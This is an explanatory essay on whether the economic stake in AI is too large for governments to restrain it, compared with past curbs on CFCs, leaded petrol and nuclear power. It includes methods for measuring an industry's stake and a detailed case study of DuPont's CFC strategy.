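# How large the economic stake in AI is compared with industries curbed in the past

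## What is being compared, and why the size of an industry might matter

The economic stake in an industry is what companies, investors, workers and customers have invested in it or expect to earn from it. Since the 1970s governments have curbed several industries in which that stake was considerable. They phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and took lead out of petrol. Some also closed nuclear power plants or forbade new ones. Much more money is now going into artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the people building it warn that it could do great harm. If governments wanted to restrain advanced AI, would the larger economic stake prevent them from doing so, even though they were able to curb these earlier industries?

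Two figures give a sense of the gap, though they measure different things. In 1987 an industry trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, estimated that a freeze on CFCs would cost the United States $1 billion between 1988 and 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there were "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made with AI. The trade group was estimating the cost of a mild restriction in one country, and had a reason to estimate high, while Amodei was roughly describing the income a whole industry might earn. A fair comparison requires measuring the same quantity for each industry.

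### The three restrictions

CFCs hardly react with other chemicals and are not toxic, which made them useful for cooling refrigerators, blowing insulating foam, cleaning electronic parts and propelling the contents of spray cans. Because they are so stable, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, a cause of skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but "essential" sprays on 17 March 1978 (EPA, 1993). Under the timetable in EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), producers had to stop making the gases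 for most sprays that October, spray makers had to stop using them in December, and shipments between states had to end the following April. Many spray makers had already switched away from CFCs. The ban did not cover refrigerators or air conditioners.

Wider limits came by treaty in September 1987, when representatives of 46 nations adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required CFC use to be frozen at its 1986 level and then halved by the end of the century, with a ten-year exemption for developing countries. DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, told the Los Angeles Times that it saw no imminent hazard and no need for the cuts, while an environmental campaigner called the treaty "only a half step". EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records that the treaty's members agreed in London in June 1990 to end production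 by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 brought the deadline forward to 1 January 1996.

Leaded petrol has a longer history, and an early attempt to restrain it failed. The additive, tetraethyl lead, stops engines knocking, which happens when fuel burns unevenly in the cylinder. Researchers at General Motors discovered this effect in 1921, and the additive went on sale in 1923. In 1924, workers making it at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey went violently insane, and several died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel. But in 1926 the US Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. Kovarik (2005) argues in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, that the companies protected their profits by falsely claiming they had no alternative.

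Federal limits came about half a century later. In January 1973 the EPA required petrol stations to offer one unleaded grade, because lead ruins catalytic converters, the exhaust-cleaning devices that carmakers were about to fit. That November, citing city children's exposure to lead, EPA (1973) limited the average lead content of all petrol to 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975, falling to 0.6 grams in 1978. EPA (1985) lowered the limit to 0.1 grams from January 1986. Leaded fuel made up 0.6 per cent of petrol sales by the time a ban on its use in road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, and EPA (1996) said that aircraft, racing cars, farm machines and boats could still use it. According to the UN Environment Programme's announcement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. The last, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021.

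Nuclear power fits the pattern less well. Reactors split uranium atoms and turn the heat into electricity. Opponents feared accidents and radioactive waste, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union in 1986 deepened those fears. But the US market for new reactors collapsed before either accident. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 42 orders in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978, then none through 2003. Utilities cancelled 124 of the 259 units they and the government had ever ordered. No federal ban caused the decline. Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* attributes it to rising construction costs, building times of over a decade, weaker demand for electricity and the accidents. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear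 Association, the industry's trade body, also stresses delays and competition from gas. Safety regulation may explain some of the cost and delay, so the American case counts only partly as restraint.

Other countries did impose bans. In November 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, against starting up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and their parliament outlawed nuclear electricity the next month. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023. But Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and in September 2026 the Italian parliament approved a law to begin overturning Italy's ban. In February 2027 the Swiss will vote on lifting their ban on new reactors, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

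### What restraint could mean for AI

Restraint means any rule or agreement that stops, caps, slows or phases out a product or activity. Governments restrained CFCs in several ways. US regulators banned one use of them in 1978, and Congress taxed their sale from 1989. The EPA halved production through permits that companies could trade, and the Montreal Protocol eventually ended production in industrialised countries. By contrast, the Dutch government's rule in the late 1970s only required a label on spray cans containing CFCs, which hardly amounts to restraint.

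Proposals for AI cover a similar range. Disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are at the weak end. They make large developers publish how they manage the dangers of their models. A licensing system would go further by requiring companies to get official approval before training or releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Governments could also cap the computing power used for training, or refuse to let certain countries buy advanced chips. Amodei favours chip controls of this kind against autocracies, along with "judicious" regulation at home. A halt would forbid the training of more capable models, perhaps for a fixed period or until developers met some test of safety. It might also withdraw existing models from sale. The industry's size may therefore make a halt unachievable without ruling out licensing.

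An industry's incumbents are the companies already making money in it or invested in it. In 1978 the American producers of bulk CFCs were Allied Chemical, DuPont, Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, Pennwalt and Racon. General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont sold the lead additive for petrol through a joint venture, the Ethyl Corporation. In nuclear power the incumbents were reactor makers and electricity utilities. In AI, they include the developers of frontier models, the chip makers that supply them and the large cloud companies that build most of the data centres, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

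Not all incumbents resist curbs, and some that do eventually stop. General Motors helped create the market for leaded petrol, but it and Standard Oil sold their interest in Ethyl in 1962. Kovarik notes that about a decade later General Motors began making cars that ran on unleaded fuel. Amodei, who runs an incumbent AI company, complains that American policymakers have rejected most of the modest rules his company has asked for.

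### Why size might matter

The usual argument that a large industry will get its way starts from how gains and losses are spread. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, writing about tariffs, imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one man. The man will work hard for the measure and nobody else will do much to save a franc, so he will probably win. Restricting a harmful product reverses the gains and losses, since a few companies stand to lose a lot and many people stand to gain a little each, but the companies will still work harder than the public.

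The American economist Mancur Olson worked out the logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and summarised it in a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson 2008). Members of a large group benefit from a common effort whether or not they take part, and no one member's contribution can secure the result. A person who wants the ozone layer intact will enjoy it if others campaign and lose it if they do not. A purely selfish person would therefore stay at home, and if everyone reasons this way there is no campaign. Five chemical companies, by contrast, each have enough at stake to justify paying for lobbyists alone, and a small group can also reward members who contribute and penalise those who do not.

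The argument is too strong if taken literally, and is better read as describing a disadvantage that the public sometimes overcomes. Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources, observes that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis" because it implies that no self-interested person would ever help to provide a public good. But large demonstrations preceded the Austrian vote, and environmental groups pressed for deeper cuts in CFCs than the treaty contained.

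Olson's reasoning depends less on the total size of a stake than on how few people or companies share it. Five companies sharing a billion dollars would make a stronger lobby than a million shopkeepers sharing the same sum. Total size matters if an industry grows while the number of leading companies stays small, because each then has more to lose and more to spend. Size may also matter because it gives other people a reason to side with the industry. Amodei points out that data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the technology companies' financial ones. He concludes that the money in AI makes it hard to pass "even the simplest measures".

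Amodei has other reasons for calling a halt untenable. He writes that the recipe for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. These reasons concern rivalry and enforcement and could hold or fail whatever an industry's sales, so evidence about the size of past industries cannot settle whether they are right.

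### Why these three cases

Many technologies have been restrained without ever becoming industries, so they have no sales to measure. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by the research group AI Impacts, includes geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), the genetic engineering of humans and several kinds of weapon, as well as nuclear power and CFCs. CFCs, leaded petrol and nuclear power had companies, plants and paying customers when restrictions arrived, so their economic stakes can be measured. CFCs were chemicals that owners of refrigerators and air conditioners depended on, and tetraethyl lead was a cheap ingredient in a much bigger fuel business. Nuclear power tied up money for decades in plants with little other use, which makes it the most similar of the three to an industry that builds data centres.

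All three cases ended in some restriction, at least in some countries, so they cannot show how often industries avoid it. A fuller sample would include tobacco and coal, which have long been known to be deadly and are still sold. The leaded petrol case helps a little, because the industry escaped national restrictions in 1926 and came under them in 1973. It had grown enormously in between, so its size cannot explain the change.

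These cases also differ from AI in the evidence of harm. The 1978 spray-can ban rested on early research, but by the time of the Montreal Protocol scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. "The hole changed everything," Rowland told the Los Angeles Times. It convinced governments that the problem was real. Doctors could measure lead in children's blood, whereas the gravest dangers people fear from AI are still forecasts. And no government thought that giving up a propellant or a petrol additive would leave it weaker than a military rival, but many officials and developers believe this about AI.

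## Choosing what to count as an industry's stake

The trade group's estimate for CFCs and Amodei's for AI differ in what they count, whose money they include and which years they cover. Anyone who measures an industry's stake has to make these three choices, which can make the estimate many times larger or smaller.

### What to count

The table below lists eight possible measures. Some are yearly flows, like a salary, and others are totals at one date, like a bank balance.

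| Measure | Type | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | Yearly flow | What customers spend on the product | The cost of making it |
| Profit | Yearly flow | What the owners keep | Growth that has not yet come |
| Capital expenditure | Yearly flow | How fast companies are building | Plant they built earlier, and whether any of it will pay |
| Sunk capital | Total at one date | Money that companies cannot get back by selling assets | What the assets will earn |
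| Market value | Total at one date | All the future profits that investors expect | Which of a company's products will earn them |
| Projected revenue | Yearly flow in a future year | Expected growth | Costs, and the chance that the forecast fails |
| Dependent equipment | Total at one date | Customers' machines that need the product | How easily the machines could run on something else |
| Jobs | Total at one date, in people | Workers who might campaign against a restriction | How soon they would find other work |

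Sales are usually the easiest figure to find for an old industry, but they overstate what its owners would lose, because much of the money goes to workers and suppliers. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues, 2022) estimates that if climate policy cut demand for oil and gas, the lost revenue that would have paid workers and suppliers would be on average four times the lost profit. Current profit can understate the stake in a young industry, where a company may report losses while investors value it at billions.

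Sunk capital can also be a poor guide to future earnings. Germany agreed to pay the power company RWE for closing its lignite (brown coal) plants early, in a deal the European Commission examined under its state aid rules. RWE would have fully written off the oldest 14 of its 16 units by the closing dates in the original law. Yet Germany calculated that eight of those 14 would have earned about €2.2 billion more if they had stayed open. The two newest units would still have had some book value, but the calculation included no lost profits for them because it stopped at the end of 2026, before they were due to close.

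Market value reflects expected future profits, but it covers a whole company. DuPont sold many products besides CFCs, so its share price cannot show what investors thought its CFC business was worth.

Dependent equipment matters most where a cheap product keeps expensive machines running. UNEP's *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989) found that CFCs made up only a small part of the final price of most goods that used them. But *The High Cost Of Cool*, from CEI, a free-market think tank critical of the CFC phase-out, estimated that the phase-out would cost $44.5 to $99.4 billion over a decade in American refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

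### Whose stake, and at what date

A restriction can cause losses well beyond the companies that make the product. Suppliers lose orders, customers may have to scrap or convert machines, and lenders may not be repaid. The producers' own losses fall on their shareholders, who may live far from any plant.

Semieniuk and colleagues traced an estimated loss of $1.4 trillion from 43,439 oil and gas fields and other production sites to the sites' ultimate owners, both people and governments. Sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accounted for 39 per cent of the loss, but owners in those countries bore about 55 per cent. Governments bore about a third of the total. At 239 companies, losses exceeded shareholders' equity by a total of $129 billion, which would leave lenders exposed. These figures measure the same $1.4 trillion at different stages, so adding the producers' losses to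 the shareholders' would count the same loss twice.

A study of political resistance naturally starts with the producers, because a few large companies can organise more easily than millions of customers. Customers' losses need to be counted separately, because they may be larger than the producers' and because, when a substitute costs more, part of what customers lose goes to producers.

The date of measurement matters because an industry can change between the first warning and the rule. Nearly half a century separated the first deaths from tetraethyl lead and the federal limits on it, so a figure from the 1920s would greatly understate the industry's stake in 1973. Measuring on the day a rule takes effect can also give too low a figure, since companies may already have started to leave the market, as many American spray makers had before the 1978 ban. The peak gives the largest number,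 but nobody can identify a peak until it has passed, so we don't know whether AI has reached one. The best comparison for AI at the end of 2026 is therefore each older industry shortly before governments decided to restrain it, with the peak as a check.

An industry's stake can change greatly in even a year or two. The average price of electricity on the German market rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022, according to the European Commission. Carbon permits also became more expensive, but a coal plant's prospects still looked very different at the two dates. Germany dealt with this by using the prices at which traders were buying electricity for future delivery. For units that had already closed, it used prices from the two weeks before each closure.

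### The stake at risk

None of the eight measures gives the amount that a restriction would destroy. A company that loses one product may sell another, and a government may pay it for its trouble. The stake at risk allows for both:

**Stake at risk = present value of profits without the restriction − present value of profits with it**

Profits under the restriction include earnings from substitutes and any compensation. Lawyers use the same subtraction to calculate damages. In an example from *Principles of Damages for Violations other than Expropriation* (2020), an asset that would have been worth $200 million is worth $150 million after a government breaks its obligations to an investor, so the damages are $50 million.

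Present value is what a future sum is worth today. Money in hand can earn a return, so a dollar due later is worth less than a dollar now. Working out how much less is called discounting, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* recommends it for comparing costs and benefits that arise in different years. With a yearly discount rate *r*, the formula is:

Present value = profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) + profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + *r*)² + profit in year 3 ÷ (1 + *r*)³, and so on

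At a rate of 10 per cent, $100 due in one year is worth about $91 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth about $39. RWE's compensation was €2.6 billion, paid in instalments running to 2029, but its present value at 7.5 per cent was €1.7 billion. Germany's figure of €2.2 billion for the lost profits was also a present value, so on these figures RWE's stake at risk was the difference, about €0.5 billion.

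The formula leaves out what the company paid for its existing plant, because the plant's value to its owner comes from its future profits, which the first term already includes. IASB's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004) similarly defines an asset's "value in use" as the present value of the cash it should generate. If the owner could sell the plant after a ban, the sale price counts among the profits with the restriction. The formula does include future spending, because the company can still avoid it. When the Netherlands closed the Hemweg coal plant, its owner Vattenfall conceded that running it beyond a certain date would have needed considerable investment, and the European Commission records that the compensation covered only the profits up to then.

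Sunk capital can still stand in for expected profits where nobody recorded any, because investors who build a plant expect it to earn back at least its cost. The cost of a new plant is therefore a rough lower limit on those profits and should never be added to them.

A hypothetical chemical company has annual sales of $500 million and a yearly profit of $100 million, which it expects to earn for ten more years. It paid $400 million for its plant. The government announces a ban that will start in two years. Once the ban starts, the company can make a substitute, but competition is fierce and it expects a profit of only $20 million a year. The government also promises it $50 million when the ban starts.

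A second hypothetical company makes an old chemical that anyone can copy, and earns $30 million a year. It holds the patents on a much more expensive substitute, which nobody will buy while the old chemical is on sale. Once a ban removes the old chemical, the company expects to earn $70 million a year from the substitute, after spending $100 million on a new plant at the end of the second year. The table shows present values over ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

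| Present value, $ million | Company hurt by the ban | Company helped by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Profits without the ban | 614 | 184 |
| Old chemical, two more years | 174 | 52 |
| Substitute, after the cost of new plant | 88 | 226 |
| Compensation | 41 | 0 |
| Profits with the ban | 303 | 278 |
| **Stake at risk** | **311** | **−94** |

The first company stands to lose $311 million, about half the value of its business. Adding the $400 million plant would raise the loss to $711 million, more than the whole business was worth. The second company has a negative stake, meaning it would gain from the ban at its customers' expense, so it has good reason to support it. DuPont's gain from CFC substitutes is a real example.

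The timing of a restriction also changes the result. If the ban had started at once, with the substitute still two years away, the first company would have lost about $165 million more. It would have missed $174 million of profit from the old chemical, but the compensation would have been worth $9 million more because it came two years sooner. The UNEP panel also warned that phasing out CFCs too quickly could raise costs by forcing companies to abandon equipment.

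The formula's weakness is that it needs two forecasts, and at most one can ever be checked. The European Commission's first review of payments to LEAG, another German lignite company, depended on such a forecast. Germany's own calculations put LEAG's lost profits above its compensation only if the company would otherwise have expanded its mines into two new areas. The Commission later approved up to €1.75 billion but left the lost profits to be calculated by formula when the plants close, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. For a growing industry such as AI, most of the stake at risk may be expansion that has not happened yet.

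### Comparing sums from different decades

There are two main ways to compare a sum from the past with one from today. One is to adjust the old sum for inflation, multiplying it by the rise in a price index since then. The other is to divide each sum by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produced, and compare the shares.

Adjusting a past cost for inflation can give a very different result from scaling it to the size of the economy. The Empire State Building cost about $41 million in 1931. In *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, Officer and Williamson put that at $606 million in 2011 dollars, based on consumer prices. A project that took the same share of American GDP in 2011 would have cost $8.09 billion. The second figure is much larger because it reflects real economic growth as well as higher prices.

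Adjusting for prices works for questions about what money could buy, such as how many lobbyists a company could hire. It is misleading for questions about an industry's importance to the economy around it, because it makes industries from smaller economies look too minor. Share of GDP is a better measure of that importance. Officer and Williamson call a fortune measured this way "economic power", the ability to influence what an economy produces. But the method gives silly results for everyday purchases. It turns a 7.7-cent loaf of bread from 1931 into one costing $15.20, and it would inflate an old lobbying budget in the same way.

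It also matters whether the stake is compared with national or world output. National output suits a national rule, such as the American spray-can ban, and world output suits a treaty. An industry concentrated in one country can be a tiny share of world output and still be important to the government that has to restrain it.

In *Defining Measures of Worth*, Williamson and Cain recommend reporting more than one comparison. An accountant's average salary in 1931 was $2,250, which is equivalent to $40,000 in 2021 when adjusted by consumer prices and more than $668,000 when adjusted by GDP. The median accountant in 2021 earned $77,250.

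### Common errors and their direction

Comparing one industry's total with another's yearly figure makes the first industry look too large. The first invented company is worth $614 million and earns $100 million a year, so comparing its value with the annual profit of an identical rival would make it look six times as large. Costs added up over many years create the same problem. The trade group's $1 billion figure for a CFC freeze covered 1988 to 2000, or roughly $80 million a year, whereas Amodei's trillions are already yearly, so comparing them directly makes the CFC stake look too large.

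Double counting along a supply chain always makes an industry look too big. The BEA, the American government's economic statistics agency, gives the example of a kayak maker that buys fibreglass, rubber and aluminium. The price of a kayak already includes the cost of these materials, so adding the fibreglass maker's sales to the kayak maker's counts the fibreglass twice. Value added avoids this by subtracting what each company buys from others. Total sales across the American economy, which include the double counting, are nearly double GDP, according to the Joint Economic Committee Republicans (2014). An industry's sales divided by GDP are therefore not strictly a share of GDP. The risk of double counting is considerable in AI, because chip makers, cloud companies and developers are one another's customers.

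Companies lobbying against a rule tend to overestimate its cost. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) describes a study by Hart Hodges of 12 environmental and workplace rules. The advance estimates, mostly from industry, were too high in all 12 cases and more than double the later cost in 11. In The American Prospect, Hodges and the economist Eban Goodstein gave the example of carmakers, who predicted in 1993 that limits on CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car. A 1997 estimate put the actual cost at $40 to $400.

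Governments' own estimates are less lopsided. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found that advance estimates were too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for six. Simpson argues that such counts do not prove bias, because if costs are occasionally enormous, a forecast that is right on average will be too high most of the time. His own test found no clear bias, but it used only 18 pairs of estimates and could easily have missed one. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, note that forecasters who overlook new technology usually overestimate costs, while those who leave out short-term disruption usually underestimate them.

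The record on CFCs is mixed too. Goodstein and Hodges reported that the estimated cost of cutting CFCs fell from $3.55 per kilogram in 1988 to $2.45 in 1993, even though the target had become stricter. But both figures were forecasts. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, used actual market prices, which are better evidence. He found that estimates from 1986 were much too high for two of the main CFCs and slightly too low for a third, and that estimates from 1988 were apparently too low. Automatically halving every old estimate would therefore be wrong.

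Treating a forecast as a fact usually exaggerates the stake in a booming industry, because forecasters assume the boom will continue. American reactor orders collapsed in the five years after 1973, so a projection from that year would have described an industry that was never built. Comparing AI's projected revenue with the actual sales of older industries therefore tends to overstate AI's relative size. A fair comparison would use actual figures for both, or compare AI's forecasts with those that people believed about the older industries at the time. Even forecasts that proved wrong have some value, because companies decide how hard to fight a rule by what they expect to lose.

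## Measuring the chlorofluorocarbon business

The CFC business was fairly small, but much bigger businesses depended on it. Around 1987, producers' worldwide sales were between $1 billion and $3 billion a year, depending on which compounds one counts. In the United States alone, the refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that needed CFCs were worth more than $100 billion. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits for over a decade and began to support them in 1986, partly because it expected to earn more from substitutes.

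### What the producers sold

The CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. But Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's strategy, call CFCs a "billion-dollar-a-year" product. Neither source specifies which compounds its figure includes or whether it covers the United States or the world. Multiplying tonnage by price explains most of the difference.

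The two most common compounds were CFC-11 and CFC-12. Producers sold 382,050 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1987, according to *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), a table published by the UN's climate secretariat, and 424,726 tonnes of CFC-12, according to a companion table. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) puts the price of CFCs at that time between $1.30 and $1.75 per kilogram. World sales of the two compounds were therefore worth between $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion, which fits Maxwell and Briscoe's description.

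Neither figure is likely to cover only American sales. Before the limits, the United States made and used 650 to 700 million pounds of CFCs a year, and CEI gives a wholesale price of under $1 per pound for the two main compounds. At that price, a year's supply would have sold for less than $700 million.

The larger figure probably covers a wider range of chemicals. The world used over a million tonnes of CFCs of all kinds in 1987, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company's tactics. At $2,250 a tonne, the price given in the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992), that would be worth about $2.3 billion. The rest of the larger figure may be CFC-22, a refrigerant that does less damage to ozone and that the Montreal Protocol did not originally restrict. The case study also quotes Joseph Glas, head of DuPont's CFC division, who said that 70 per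 cent of $3 billion in worldwide sales was about to be "regulated out of existence". That would put the restricted business at about $2.1 billion a year.

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. A quarter of a $2.7 billion market is about $675 million, or roughly 2 per cent of DuPont's total 1987 sales of about $30 billion. CFCs probably made up a small share of its profit too. Maxwell and Briscoe call the business only marginally profitable, and even a 10 per cent margin would have produced less than 4 per cent of the company's net income of about $1.8 billion.

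### What depended on CFCs

The industry preferred to cite figures that included its customers. In 1975, when Congress and several states were considering limits on spray cans, a DuPont spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Industry representatives later gave Congress's auditors larger estimates, saying that 5,000 businesses used CFCs to produce $28 billion worth of goods and services a year and that installed products relying on CFCs were worth over $135 billion, according to GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989).

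CEI put American refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment at "over $100 billion" in one passage and about $135 billion in another. The second figure matches the industry's, so it may not be an independent estimate.

These totals cover everything that contained or used a CFC, including the steel and the motor in each refrigerator. They would equal the loss from a ban only if nobody could make refrigerators or sprays without CFCs. The loss can be much smaller than the total. In *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons*, a study for the European Commission, Kendall, Bevington and Crayston (1978) counted about 43,000 jobs in Europe's aerosol industry, in addition to 2,300 in CFC production. They expected restrictions on CFC sprays to eliminate no more than 3,000 of the aerosol jobs, because most companies could fill their cans with other gases.

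Refrigeration was harder to change. The National Academies assumed that Americans owned 80 million refrigerators, 100 million car air conditioners and 100,000 chillers, the large machines that cool office buildings. Most needed a particular refrigerant and a continuing supply of it for topping up. The speed of a phase-out mattered more to their owners than the price of the chemical.

### Why DuPont changed sides

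DuPont's CFC business had been struggling since the campaign against spray cans. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFC propellants. Other companies followed, threatening as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the American ban cost DuPont and other US producers an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. European producers kept their aerosol customers, but the US producers now had more factories than they needed and could not raise prices. Adjusted for inflation, their prices stayed level for more than a decade.

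DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. No customer would pay more for a substitute while cheap CFCs were legal. Political pressure also eased in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding the research. In its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided an incentive to bring other chemicals into use.

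The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the threat of regulation. By 1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. Joseph Steed, an environmental manager in DuPont's CFC division, and Kevin Fay, director of the industry's trade group, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. If only the United States had imposed rules, American producers could have lost sales while foreign rivals carried on, as happened with the spray-can ban. A treaty would restrain all producers, and DuPont's support for one depended on assurances that it would give European producers no advantage.

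A worldwide limit would also create customers for substitutes. Manufacturers planning to expand would not keep using a chemical that might run short. The industry expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The substitutes were difficult to make and needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could compete. Refrigerator makers could tolerate the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of their costs.

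In September 1986 the trade group announced its support for international limits, and DuPont followed. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten. The company accepted the treaty's 50 per cent cut because it preferred that to faster American rules.

### DuPont's stake at risk

A restriction could leave DuPont better off. To illustrate, suppose that in 1986 it sold $600 million of CFCs and kept 5 per cent, or $30 million, as profit. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, twenty years of that annual profit has a present value of about $255 million.

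Now suppose that a worldwide phase-out ends CFC sales after five years, just as substitutes become available, and that DuPont then spends $500 million on new plant. The substitutes replace a quarter of its tonnage at five times the price, so annual sales rise to $750 million. With fewer competitors, DuPont keeps 15 per cent of sales as profit, or about $112 million a year. In present value, the first five years of CFC profits are worth $114 million, and fifteen years of profit from substitutes, less the cost of the plant, add $221 million. The total is $335 million instead of $255 million, so DuPont's stake at risk is about minus $80 million.

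The sales figure and the price rise follow roughly from the evidence, but the margins, the cost of the plant and the tonnage are guesses. The tonnage matters a great deal. If substitutes replaced only 15 per cent of it, DuPont would lose about $130 million, almost as much as the $141 million it would lose with no substitute, so it was taking a real commercial risk. Its electronics customers later switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. According to Andersen and colleagues, other fluorinated chemicals eventually replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15 per cent of their uses.

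Limits on production offered another source of profit, because they raise prices and companies with permission to produce can keep the increase. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated that limits on CFCs would transfer $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion from American consumers by 2000, and that producers would receive this money if the government gave them quotas. DuPont had half of American capacity, so it might have received $1 billion to $3.7 billion, far more than it stood to gain or lose in the calculation above.

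Steed denied that DuPont expected a windfall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. But an analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* said that the company's CFC profits had risen by 50 per cent in 1987, before the treaty took effect. Congress later took some of the gain through a tax.

Quotas better explain why DuPont kept supporting limits than why it first supported them, since the EPA had not settled on quotas in 1986. Quotas also gave producers a reason to delay substitutes. The EPA calculated that, under pessimistic assumptions, holding substitutes back for two years would add more than $10 billion to the transfers. DuPont instead tried to open a commercial plant for substitutes before the end of 1988. It may have feared that a competitor would open one first.

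### Whether DuPont followed the science

DuPont explained its conduct differently. Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's view had developed with the best available science. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, DuPont had promised to stop making any CFC if reputable evidence showed that it endangered health by depleting ozone. Its defenders could say that it kept the promise once such evidence existed.

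The events of March 1988 support this account. On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists, including DuPont's Mac McFarland, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. By the end of the month DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

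Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, arguing that DuPont's managers had already decided in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes, and that the new findings only sped up the move. The managers also knew that the panel's report would lead to stricter rules. One vice-president urged his colleagues to announce a phase-out before a rival did, so that DuPont would get the credit.

Profit alone cannot explain when DuPont came to support limits. Its margins had been poor since the late 1970s and it already knew of possible substitutes, yet it did not support limits until after the discovery of the ozone hole. Steed and McFarland had also reviewed the science in June 1986 and concluded that growing production would deplete ozone significantly. But European producers had access to the same science and still resisted. Most likely, the science made regulation hard to avoid, and DuPont then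 preferred a treaty because of its position in the market.

Some observers have suggested that expiring patents made DuPont willing to abandon CFCs. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents did not influence the decision.

### Why European producers held out

European companies still depended on spray cans, which accounted for 70 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the European Economic Community in 1977, compared with 38 per cent elsewhere. Kendall and colleagues calculated that a ban on most CFC sprays from 1982 would reduce sales of the two compounds to 41.5 per cent of their 1977 level. The factories would then run at less than 40 per cent of capacity, too little to stay viable.

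The European Community's ten CFC producers had small combined sales of about $218 million a year, converted from European units of account. Most European governments refused to copy the American ban on CFCs in sprays, and companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFC propellants for another decade. Alternatives were already available, since European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs after the ban.

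When DuPont changed its policy, its rivals feared that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to exploit it. The European industry reluctantly accepted the idea of a global limit, but only one high enough to let production keep growing. Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as obstructive even after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

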